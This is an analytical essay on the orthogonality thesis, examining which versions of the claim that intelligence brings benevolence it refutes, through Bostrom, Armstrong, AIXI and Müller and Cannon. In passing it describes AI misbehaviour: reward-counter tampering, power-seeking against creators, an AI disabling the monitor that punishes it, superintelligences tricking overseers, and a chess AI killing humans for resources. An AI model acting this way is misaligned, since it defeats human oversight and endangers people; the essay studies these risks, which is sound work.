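# Which versions of the claim that intelligence brings benevolence the orthogonality thesis refutes

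## The claim that intelligence brings benevolence, and the orthogonality thesis

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to be good because it is intelligent. The usual reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, roughly the view that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still want almost anything. But "intelligence brings benevolence" can mean several different things, and the thesis contradicts only some of them.

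The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh expressed this hope in an Arab News column on 1 October 2026. He grants that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but asks whether the highest levels of intelligence might favour cooperation, kindness and less suffering over domination. In his experience, the most intelligent people "tend to also be among the kindest". He suggests that a mind far beyond the human level might also discover that cruelty and subjugation are inefficient or self-defeating. He adds that the fear of a power-hungry machine may be a projection, since human intelligence developed amid scarcity and tribal competition and machine intelligence need not develop that way.

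These grounds support different conclusions. The remark about kind, clever people describes a pattern, which can have exceptions. The remark about cruelty concerns strategy, and a machine could avoid cruelty because it is wasteful without caring about anybody. The point about projection removes one reason to expect hostility but gives no reason to expect kindness. Rafizadeh also notes that he is not using "intelligence" in its traditional sense, and he ends by picturing the most intelligent system as the one that helps and heals. If this is a definition, every highly intelligent machine would be kind by definition, but people would still have to worry about an unkind machine that could outplan all of them.

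### The thesis and its terms

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would represent an agent that could exist. He restated this as the claim that an agent of nearly any intelligence could, in principle, have nearly any final goal, and he qualified both halves of the claim with "more or less".

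Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", the ability to work out what will happen and which actions will bring about what one wants. Philosophers also call this instrumental rationality. The word means only this here, unless a writer asks for something richer. Bostrom illustrates how little it includes with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains, except those on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner who efficiently schedules painful events, such as dental surgery, for Tuesdays.

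A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to another goal, or as a stepping stone, as Häggström (2021) puts it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips might study metallurgy, earn money and treat its customers courteously, then drop all three once they no longer helped it make paperclips.

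Benevolence means caring about the welfare of others, humans included, for its own sake. It is therefore a final goal, and the courteous paperclip-maker does not have it. Knowing what is right is not enough to make someone benevolent either. Bostrom lists "benevolent concern for others", scientific curiosity and humility among the values that people associate with wisdom, and concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level) will necessarily share them. He does not rule out that one could.

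Bostrom's repeated hedge, "more or less", allows for exceptions to the thesis. He accepts that a system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks the thesis is false if read literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that merely checking them would cripple the agent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) takes the hedge to mean that Bostrom was describing what one should typically expect to be possible. It also distinguishes a strong reading, on which a given intelligence and a given goal can be combined in any environment, from a weak one, on which they can be combined in at least one.

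None of these exceptions supports the claim that intelligence brings benevolence. Calculating the digits of pi, one of Bostrom's stock examples, is a simple goal that makes no reference to anybody's intelligence, so the exceptions do not apply to it. An agent with only that goal would not be benevolent, and one environment in which such an agent could exist is enough for a counterexample.

### From intelligence to a good result

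In the online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong describes the popular form of the hope as a feeling that a very clever machine "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". This hope is a chain of five links: the machine is intelligent, it therefore comes to know what is right, it therefore wants to do what is right, it therefore does it, and people are better off as a result. Some versions skip a link. Anyone who thinks kindness serves the machine's own goals can argue from intelligence to kind conduct without mentioning morality, but then has to explain why kindness always serves those goals.

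The step from intelligence to moral knowledge looks the easiest to defend. Dung observes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a smarter person should, other things equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality.

Bostrom had already granted most of this nine years before he published the orthogonality thesis. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He argued that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, such an intellect would do it better than human thinkers. He also suggested that people unsure how to value an outcome could ask the machine to estimate what they would have concluded after thinking about it for a very long time, with better memories and better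 brains.

In the paper's next section, Bostrom gives the designers the job of choosing the machine's top-level goal. He calls the choice "of the utmost importance" and wants them to choose friendliness. He says the same intellect might instead aim only to make paperclips and resist every attempt to change that aim.

A machine might answer a moral question correctly and have no use for the answer, unless its goal happened to supply one. There is no contradiction in this, just as a historian can work out exactly what a medieval monk believed he owed to God and feel no inclination to fast. Moral knowledge may differ from historical knowledge in that it motivates anyone who really has it. Philosophers call this view motivational internalism and disagree about whether it is true. Bostrom's 2003 paper does not address that dispute. It says that a paperclip-making superintelligence "seems perfectly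 possible", which shows that a person can consistently accept that intelligence brings moral knowledge and doubt that moral knowledge brings benevolence, but it leaves the argument for that doubt to later work.

Bostrom gives a reason why a starting goal would tend to last. An agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goal, and by that standard the change usually looks like a loss. This applies equally to the goal of being friendly and the goal of making paperclips. He restricts the point to minds with a definite top goal, which he doubts humans have.

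Even if the machine does acquire a moral motive, it may have other motives too. Bostrom points out in the 2012 paper that an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs about the good incline it to do, much as hunger can lead a person to break a diet they believe they should keep.

Even kind conduct can turn out badly for humans, and Bostrom's 2003 paper also gives examples of this. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, and it would then be very good to a few people. Well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in the goal, and the machine might then bring about what Bostrom calls a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. He also leaves open how a friendly machine should divide its goodwill between people and nonhuman creatures, though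 he argues that all humans should get a significant share. A machine that gave equal weight to every creature able to suffer might be more moral than its makers but do less for them than they had hoped.

### Three questions and eight versions

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe the belief that better performance brings better morals as an unspoken assumption. Part of the problem is that nobody has to say exactly what they are assuming. Answering three questions makes the assumption explicit.

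- Which agents does the claim cover? It might be all possible agents, or all those that people could build, or only those that people will build. A claim about all possible agents is philosophy, while a claim about the machines that companies will build is closer to a forecast.
- How strong is the connection? Either an intelligent agent must be benevolent, or intelligent agents tend to be, with exceptions allowed.
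- Which links of the chain does the claim assert? Someone may mean only that a superintelligence would know right from wrong, or that it would also care, or that people would in fact be safe.

Writers on the subject have defended at least eight versions:

1. Every highly intelligent agent must be benevolent, whatever its origin and design.
2. An agent able to question its own goals would give up bad ones, a view that Häggström finds in the work of Müller and Cannon and disputes.
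3. Some moral argument would persuade every rational mind. Armstrong cites a candidate from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978).
4. There are moral facts, and they motivate whoever knows them.
5. Smarter agents tend to be kinder, as Rafizadeh finds clever people to be.
6. Intelligent agents will be kind because cooperation pays, which is Rafizadeh's thought about self-defeating cruelty.
7. AI trained on human writing takes on human values along with human knowledge.
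8. AI models behave better as they grow more capable.

Both critics and believers can easily confuse these claims in conversation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists a view under the heading "Superintelligence is Benevolence". Its holders observe that humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced, and extrapolate the trend to machines. The paper answers that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, and cites the orthogonality thesis as a direct demonstration. That is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence must bring benevolence, but the people described were extending a trend, which can continue without holding in every case.

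### What a possibility can refute

The necessity claim, that every highly intelligent agent must be benevolent, covers all possible agents, including those nobody will ever meet. The orthogonality thesis implies that some possible agent is highly intelligent and not benevolent, so if the thesis is true, the necessity claim is false. The thesis itself still has to be shown to be true, which its defenders try to do mainly by describing planning machinery that would serve any goal.

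A tendency claim has a different form. It compares proportions:

P(benevolent | highly intelligent) > P(benevolent | less intelligent)

If intelligence tends to bring benevolence, benevolent agents make up a larger share of highly intelligent agents than of less intelligent ones. Suppose engineers built a thousand brilliant machines and a thousand dull ones, and 990 of the brilliant machines cared about people but only 400 of the dull ones did. The tendency would be very strong, yet the orthogonality thesis would also be true, and the ten brilliant, uncaring machines would be examples of it. The thesis would still be true if all the brilliant machines cared, because it requires only that an uncaring one could exist. It would also be true if only ten of them cared. Since the thesis is consistent with all these outcomes, we can't use it alone to predict which to expect. We also need a premise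 about how common each combination of intelligence and benevolence is in some actual population, such as the models that companies train by a particular method.

Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. He adds that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. If so, that would count against expecting benevolence by default. But this claim about engineering is separate from the thesis, and the evidence for it has to come from how people actually build AI.

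He later put this less carefully, calling intelligence and final goals "independent variables" in a passage that *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes. Statisticians call two variables independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the other, and in that sense the phrase would rule out any tendency for intelligence and goals to go together. But the explanation he attaches is again only about which combinations are possible. Armstrong explicitly declines to show that the two vary freely in any dynamical sense, and he treats the thesis as a claim about which agents can exist.

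Which agents the claim covers matters as much as how strong a connection it asserts. If someone says that every machine people *could* build must be benevolent, refuting them requires an agent that people could build, not just a conceivable one. Armstrong defends the thesis for both conceivable and buildable agents. He concedes that his results do not prove it for buildable ones, though he thinks they make it much more likely. The thesis does not contradict the prediction that every superintelligence people *will* build will be benevolent, which could come true through good engineering or luck. Armstrong writes that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

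Refuting the orthogonality thesis would not establish that intelligence brings benevolence either. Armstrong's draft of *General purpose intelligence* separates two ways in which the thesis could fail for the superintelligences that humans might design. There might be some goals that none of them could have, or they might all converge on a small set of goals. Either would contradict the thesis, but the claim about benevolence requires the second, and requires the small set to consist of kind goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), an attack on the separation of intelligence from values, argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true, but it doesn't imply benevolence, because the survival and flourishing are the organism's own and can come at others' expense, as a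 tapeworm's do.

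## The claim that every highly intelligent agent must be benevolent

Armstrong calls the view that any sufficiently intelligent being would necessarily behave morally "a surprisingly common one". His examples include Kornai, who builds on Gewirth's moral argument, and Waser, who thinks any AI that starts out under some mild constraints will tend towards certain moralities.

Written out in full, the necessity claim is:

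For every possible agent x, if x is highly intelligent, then x is benevolent.

Its exact denial is:

There is a possible agent x that is highly intelligent and not benevolent.

One possible agent that is highly intelligent but not benevolent would refute the claim, however rare such agents are. Similarly, the number 2 refutes the claim that every prime number is odd, even though all of the infinitely many other primes are odd.

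The orthogonality thesis is a much stronger claim than the denial that every highly intelligent agent must be benevolent. It holds that for more or less every final goal G, a highly intelligent agent with goal G could exist. Refuting the necessity claim takes only one such G, which can be any goal that leaves out other people's welfare. Someone who rejects the thesis because they believe most conceivable goals are impossible for an intelligent mind can still refute the necessity claim if one uncaring goal remains possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) words the thesis almost as weakly as this denial, stating that the fact that people have trained a very intelligent system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals", such as human welfare.

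Some highly intelligent humans have not been benevolent. Armstrong begins his paper with scientists, whose ethics he calls "all over the map". Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and a few scientists did real evil, among them Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. If "highly intelligent" means as intelligent as a very clever person, the necessity claim is false. Its defenders therefore have to limit it to agents more intelligent than any human. Nobody has met such an agent, so the question is what could exist.

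### Four plans and two goals

Suppose an agent can act on one of four plans, with these results:

| Plan | Paperclips made | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 90 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 80 |

A weak planner finds only A and B, while a strong planner finds all four options. Both predict the results correctly, so the strong planner's only advantage is that it searches better.

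If both planners want as many paperclips as possible, the weak one picks A and the strong one picks C. Paperclip production rises from 10 to 90, and the number of people helped falls from 2 to 0. If both want to help as many people as possible, the weak planner picks B and the strong one picks D, so the number helped rises from 6 to 80. The same extra search ability serves either goal. Bostrom makes the general point that intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal".

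Suppose an agent has mixed goals and values each person helped as much as 1.2 paperclips. To the weak planner, A is worth 10 + 2 × 1.2 = 12.4 and B is worth 4 + 6 × 1.2 = 11.2, so it picks A, which helps fewer people. To the strong planner, C is worth 90 and D is worth 5 + 80 × 1.2 = 101, so it picks D, which helps eighty people. The agent values people the same amount in both cases, but better search found a plan that gives up fewer paperclips per person helped. Someone who saw only the change in behavior might conclude that intelligence had made the agent kind. If it had valued people at zero, finding more plans would have led it to help them only when the plan with the most paperclips happened to do so.

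The example shows how a highly intelligent, uncaring agent would work, but not that one could exist, because its planner is only a table and a rule for reading it. Armstrong tries to fill that gap in his 2013 paper. He starts with agents that exist only in mathematics, then considers agents that could physically exist, then human-level machines that people could build, and finally superintelligences that people could build. He uses an informal test for an agent's goals. If the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, such as making ice cream whatever the circumstances, those outcomes are among its goals.

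### Agents that exist only in theory

Armstrong's main example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Hutter sets out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much total reward as possible in a world it initially knows nothing about.

It does this in the following way:

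1. It takes every computable environment, meaning every world that some computer program could simulate, as a hypothesis about where it is.
2. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight according to the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit of program halves the weight, so a world that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight.
3. As observations come in, it drops the hypotheses that they contradict and shifts weight to those that predicted them well.
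4. It works out the expected reward of every course of action, averaged over the remaining hypotheses by weight, takes the first action of the best one, and starts again.

The matching measure of intelligence, due to Legg and Hutter, scores a policy π (a complete rule for what to do in every situation) like this:

score(π) = sum over all computable environments ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the environment ν, and V(π, ν) is π's expected total reward in ν. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this means no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, though AIXI may not do best in every individual environment.

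The formula works the same way whatever the reward is for. Armstrong pairs any measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent only for bringing about the states the goal describes. If the signal tracks paperclips, an agent using the same formula pursues paperclips. He concludes that the thesis "seems true" in the extreme theoretical case, having written "trivially true" in the earlier draft.

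Armstrong also wrote in the draft that AIXI works with any utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them). A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI maximises a reward channel, which is part of its own sensory input, rather than anything in the world. Armstrong thanked the commenter, and the published version mentions only agents that maximise a reward signal. The difference matters because an AIXI that gets its reward from a paperclip counter has a strong incentive to tamper with the counter.

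*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) closes part of this gap. It replaces total reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and proves that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future can change the utility only slightly. The wider class of utility functions gives AIXI far more possible goals. But the utility function still scores only what the agent does and perceives, so an agent that likes the sight of paperclips might be satisfied with a convincing picture of them.

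This is a gap for the full thesis, because the thesis covers goals such as "as many actual paperclips as possible". The necessity claim fails either way, because an agent that wants only a high number on its reward channel does not care about anyone. Wyeth and Hutter mention an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it.

AIXI is the best possible agent only relative to a choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs its programs, and nobody has a neutral way of making that choice. The choice matters because the length of a program depends on the machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also shows that if one measures intelligence with a different machine from the one AIXI uses, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while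 an ordinary computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. But none of this makes AIXI's intelligence depend on a kind goal. A bad choice of machine could handicap an AIXI that gets reward for helping people just as it could handicap one that gets reward for paperclips.

This stage is the closest to a proof, since AIXI is provably optimal under its own weighting. But no computer could run AIXI, even with unlimited time. A defender of the necessity claim can reasonably say that a "possible agent" should be one that could physically exist.

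### Agents that could physically exist

Armstrong next imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G. The super-agent would produce the most effective design that physics permits, and that design is the real-world agent he is looking for. It does not matter that the super-agent is impossible, because the thought experiment only uses it to find a design that was possible anyway.

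The weak point is the word "effective". The super-agent would find the best physically possible pursuer of G, but even that might be poor. If the laws of nature somehow ruled out efficient paperclip-makers, even a perfect designer couldn't make one. The thought experiment therefore can't prove that such an agent is possible, though it does show how strange it is to deny that possibility.

Armstrong lists seven claims that anyone who rejects the thesis must hold. The first is that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. He acknowledges that the other six follow from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is. A designer with unlimited resources and intelligence would fail to make such an algorithm, and so would a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive. A rich society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so, and neither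 could any society of aliens. No training by reward could produce an efficient agent that pursues G, and no evolutionary pressure could either.

The claim about a rich society is the easiest to test with paperclips, and it looks absurd, because a wealthy country that wanted paperclips above all else could obviously make a great many. Armstrong counts the society itself as the agent and suggests that a threat from some powerful being could motivate it. But a society acting under threat has survival as its final goal and paperclips only as a means, so it is not quite the agent he needs. The example still shows that a mind can be skilled at making paperclips without caring about them. Someone who denies that a paperclip-lover could be equally skilled has to explain why the skill would disappear once the agent wanted paperclips for their own sake.

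A commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that his list makes the thesis look harder to deny than it is. The seven claims are extraordinary for a goal picked at random, but a person who rejects the thesis only has to say that they hold for *some* goal, and there are a great many to choose from. This is a fair criticism of Armstrong's argument for the full thesis, but it doesn't help a defender of the necessity claim, who has to accept the seven claims for *every* goal that isn't benevolent, including paperclips, the digits of pi, revenge, and winning at chess.

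### Human-level machines that people could build

People might never be able to build some of the agents that could exist. Armstrong therefore asks what follows if people can build human-level AI, meaning an AI that does any task at least as well as an average human. From here on, he claims only to make the thesis more likely, and he defends a weaker version in which high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little.

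Some AI designs keep the goal in a separate utility function, which a programmer could replace. Armstrong treats the thesis as trivial for these designs. His other arguments are for designs without a separate utility function, such as neural networks, evolved programs and humans.

The simplest argument is that if someone has ever had a goal, people who can build human-level AI can probably build one with a similar goal. The clearest case is a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular human mind. Human motives include those of religious saints, serial killers, and the many people who once enjoyed public executions. A commenter objected that some serial killers hate their compulsion, so killing may not really be a final goal for them. Armstrong replied that he was arguing only that examples exist, so it makes no difference if some people are not examples. His logic is right, because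 a faithful copy of one clever person who likes cruelty and has no wish to change would be enough to refute the claim.

Next, Armstrong tries to turn instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them any less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting the threatened person and the gunman into one machine. One part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything. The other is a monitor, which can be stupid because it only has to measure progress towards goal G and punish or erase the first part if there isn't enough.

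It is doubtful that the whole machine would have G as its final goal. The clever part's goal is to survive, and the surest way to do so may be to disable the monitor. Armstrong suggests that a sufficiently human-like mind would adopt the monitor's goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but this is a guess about psychology. If the guess is wrong, the result is a capable machine whose only goal is its own survival. Such a machine would not have G as its final goal, but it would still be intelligent without being benevolent.

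His remaining methods extend the range further. Engineers could randomly change a program and then use evolution to restore its lost ability, which would undo only some of the change in its goals. They could combine two agents into one system that negotiates a joint goal, or build an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate some other agent, even one that no longer exists. To pursue that aim, the anti-agent would need to understand exactly what the other agent wants. If it could understand its victim thoroughly and still do harm, then understanding people does not guarantee caring about them.

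### Superintelligences that people could build

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the last stage. People would have to create a superintelligence through some process, such as directed evolution or a machine that repeatedly improves itself, and that process might be unable to produce some goals. He calls the failure *incompleteness* if large categories of goals are out of reach. The stronger failure is *convergence*, in which all human-designed superintelligences end up with one of a set of goals smaller than the present range of human motives. The claim that every highly intelligent agent must be benevolent requires convergence on kind goals.

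His main argument against convergence starts with a group of people, or an AI, that has goal G and sets out to build a superintelligence that shares it. If these builders suspected that very intelligent machines drift towards some other goal, they would do everything they could to prevent it, since such a machine would serve G less well. Immoral builders would try to program the machine not to care about morality. Convergence requires every such attempt to fail, for the vast majority of goals, even when the builders know about the drift. He also asks why failed attempts should always err in the same direction, when accidents and faulty programming might produce more varied results.

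Armstrong admits that this argument works less well against incompleteness. It is easier to believe that some kinds of goal are impossible for a highly intelligent agent to have than that nearly all of them are.

The Oracle argument does not depend on the builders' efforts to control a superintelligence's goals. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If the weak planner from the four-plan example has the paperclip goal and access to an Oracle, it can ask which plans are available and what each would produce. The answers give it the whole table, so it picks C. Neither part is a superintelligence with a paperclip goal, but the combined system behaves like one. To avoid this result, a defender of the necessity claim has to say that nobody could build an Oracle that would answer such an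 agent.

The defender might say that any mind that could give the answers would care about people, foresee how the agent would use the answers, and refuse. That is consistent, but it means that no mind can predict accurately at a superhuman level without being kind. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions. If the Oracle is impossible, only agents with certain goals can have this general skill, and they would lose it if their goals changed.

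He also imagines a large committee of human-level AIs, devoted to G, that checks everything a superintelligence does. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is so far beyond human ability that it can trick or seduce any such committee. For someone who thinks minds converge only above some threshold of intelligence, he suggests linking many AIs just below the threshold into one system.

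According to Armstrong, a person who still denies the thesis for superintelligences must accept all of the following:

- For some goals G, an agent with G that is able to build a superintelligence cannot build one that shares G, although such a superintelligence could exist.
- G cannot arise by accident, and errors do little to widen the range of goals.
- Nobody can build an Oracle or a general-purpose planner, or put a superintelligence's planning ability to a different use.
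- A superintelligence will always be able to trick its overseers, however careful they are.
- People can create an algorithm that performs certain actions if they leave it running afterwards, but not one that performs the same actions if they then switch it off.
- An AI will always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake, so nobody can give it goals that lie wholly inside a game and trade favours there for its help here.
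- No trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

Some of these seven claims are easier to accept than others. Many people who worry about AI already believe the one about overseers, at least for a mind far beyond ours. The claims are also not independently improbable, because a single cause could make several of them true at once. A commenter on the draft suggested that a machine might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that the same ability might reliably lead it to decide that one particular goal is the right one. Many of the claims would then follow.

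Armstrong asked in reply why philosophical ability should differ from mathematical ability, which nobody expects to lead all minds to a single goal. The commenter answered that philosophers tend to avoid arbitrariness, and that the ultimate philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. Even this would not establish the necessity claim, because a machine that converged on its own pleasure would not be benevolent. The commenter would also have to explain why other people's pleasure should count. The idea that such reflection would improve an agent's goals relies on a richer sense of intelligence than skill at planning. Armstrong told the commenter that he wanted to show convergence to be "very unlikely, not that it's impossible", which is about the most his last two stages can support.

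Another commenter suggested that opponents of the thesis could fall back on a weaker position, that an efficient agent might have a bad goal but any slight drift in its values would soon lead it to the right one. Opponents who take this position give up the claim that every highly intelligent agent must be benevolent, because they accept that such an agent could exist and be uncaring until its values drift.

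### Why the exceptions do not help

Armstrong excludes some strange goals from the thesis because they refer to the agent's own intelligence. One is the goal of proving "the Gödel statement for the being I would be if I were more intelligent". Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system of a certain strength, a true statement that the system cannot prove. The statement that an agent with this goal is trying to prove therefore changes whenever the agent improves. Simpler examples are wanting to be much less efficient, and wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be much less efficient. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how an agent with such a goal could have become intelligent.

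Armstrong excludes goals as too complex if they would take, say, five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. Bostrom adds that a goal has to be connected to the processes that make an agent's decisions, which also takes processing power. One commenter pointed out that if a goal is a complete ranking of possible worlds, there are uncountably many goals, so no language could express more than a vanishingly small fraction of them. In that sense, almost all goals are exceptions to the thesis. An impossible goal need not be an exception, though, and Armstrong thinks an intelligent agent could spend its time trying to disprove a basic rule of logic.

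Each exception removes some goals from the range that intelligent agents can have. The necessity claim is true only if every uncaring goal is removed, and none of the exceptions removes making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi. The limit on complexity may even rule out kindness first, because a full account of human welfare would be far longer than a definition of a paperclip. A mind that wants to be stupid isn't benevolent either, so if it could be highly intelligent even briefly before getting its wish, it would be a counterexample to the necessity claim.

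### Whether the example assumes its conclusion

The table of four plans has one column for paperclips and another for people, and changing the agent's goal means reading a different column. A critic could say that the example assumes the separation between goals and intelligence that it is meant to demonstrate. One commenter on Armstrong's draft suspected that treating goals as a distinct part of the mind was "smuggling in conclusions".

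The criticism would be decisive if the example were meant to show that all minds work this way. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible agent, so a critic of that claim may choose an agent with a separate goal. The critic still cannot assume that this agent would be highly intelligent. There are three recent arguments that it would not be, or that separating goals from intelligence would have serious drawbacks.

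The first concerns the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts and consequences matter to a decision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that an intelligence without built-in values to direct its search would face a combinatorial explosion of possibilities, which no physical computer could evaluate. The four-plan example avoids this problem because the plans are already listed, whereas a real planner would have to find plan C among an astronomical number of useless ones.

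This is a good reason to doubt that a mind shaped by one goal would perform equally well if given another. A surgeon's trained attention would be of limited use in a paperclip factory. But that doesn't rule out a brilliant factory manager whose habits of attention had formed around wire, machinery and suppliers. Built-in values also need not be kind, as the tapeworm shows.

The second argument comes from *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post that describes a trade-off between generality and specialisation. A system that can pursue any goal equally well lies at the fully general extreme, which the post describes as "prohibitively expensive". This is plausible, and it matters for predicting what companies will build. But one specialised machine with a single uncaring goal, rather than a fully general one, is enough to refute the necessity claim, and the trade-off makes specialised machines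 easier to build.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* claims to refute the thesis outright. It starts from the fact that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and it treats that machine as a kind of body, which interprets everything AIXI does. It argues that intelligence depends on the body and that bodies favour some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent. The argument may count against the strongest readings of the thesis, on which any mind could take on any goal without loss. But the paper also holds that every body can be optimal for some goal, and it gives no reason to think that this goal would be kind rather than, for example, hunting people.

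Human beings show that an agent can be a counterexample even if its goals can't be separated from its intelligence. No one has found a part of the brain that holds a person's final goals separately from their knowledge and skill. Ishii was a capable scientist, and his values were cruel even though they may have been thoroughly entangled with his intelligence. A defender of the necessity claim therefore has to explain why minds above the human level could not be both intelligent and cruel, as human minds can be.

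## The claim that an agent able to question its goals would give up bad ones

The strong planner in the four-plan example never asks whether paperclips are worth making. People do question their own aims and sometimes change them. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that a machine able to escape human control could do the same.

They criticize the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine needs general intelligence to escape control, which is like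 human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that the agent takes as given. An argument that switches meanings in this way is invalid.

Their reasoning about goals runs roughly as follows:

1. To escape human control, an agent needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and judge what matters.
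2. An agent with general intelligence can ask whether its goals are worth having.
3. Humans who ask this sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones, so we should expect a more intelligent agent to be able to do so too.
4. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence.
5. The thesis therefore does not show that an agent able to escape human control could have just any goal.

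Anyone who wants to conclude that the agent would be benevolent has to add two more steps:

6. An agent that questions a bad goal will give it up.
7. It will replace the bad goal with one that includes the welfare of others.

Müller and Cannon say little in support of steps 6 and 7. One of them opened a forum thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, to invite criticism. When a commenter there raised the matter, the reply was that the pair perhaps assume the results of reflection "are not random". The commenter answered that this is not enough, because machines could also converge on a value system in which humans are evil beings who enslaved them. Müller and Cannon even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that these might persuade a superintelligence, though it might not harm anybody as a result.

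### What "intelligent" has to mean

Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays shows how much depends on the definition. Bostrom allows that he could be a superb planner. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues against this using the philosopher Sharon Street's account of such a person, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, because she does care about pain on the present day. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plot. Petersen concludes that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week, which makes her a bad planner even by Bostrom's standards.

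This is a good objection to calling Hortense a superb planner, because her goals change from day to day and conflict with each other. It doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, whose goal stays the same.

Suppose, though, that Parfit is right that some goals are irrational in themselves, and that turning people into paperclips is one of them. If "intelligent" means "fully rational", no intelligent agent would have that goal. The orthogonality thesis does not contradict this, because it concerns only planning skill. Bostrom says his thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and act on, since a brilliant planner might lack some other faculty that full rationality requires.

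So the thesis does not refute the claim if intelligence includes good judgment about goals. But that definition excludes brilliant planners with terrible goals, which would still be dangerous. Bostrom gives this as his reason for using the narrower definition, which is more useful for predicting what a system will do. Müller and Cannon can answer him only if step 1 is true and a machine without good judgment about goals could not escape control.

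### Whether the line is arbitrary

They support step 1 with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A computer has the goal of playing chess as well as possible. It works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help, and eventually that killing all humans would be the safest course. To get there, it has to reason about the world outside the game, which an ordinary chess program can't do because it has no information about anything beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like.

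Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that if a machine can widen its view from the chessboard to the power station, any point at which it stops before asking whether chess matters is arbitrary.

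The machine has a reason to stop there, however, because thinking about power stations helps it win at chess and thinking about whether chess matters usually doesn't. The general doesn't question her final goal either, since she gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war.

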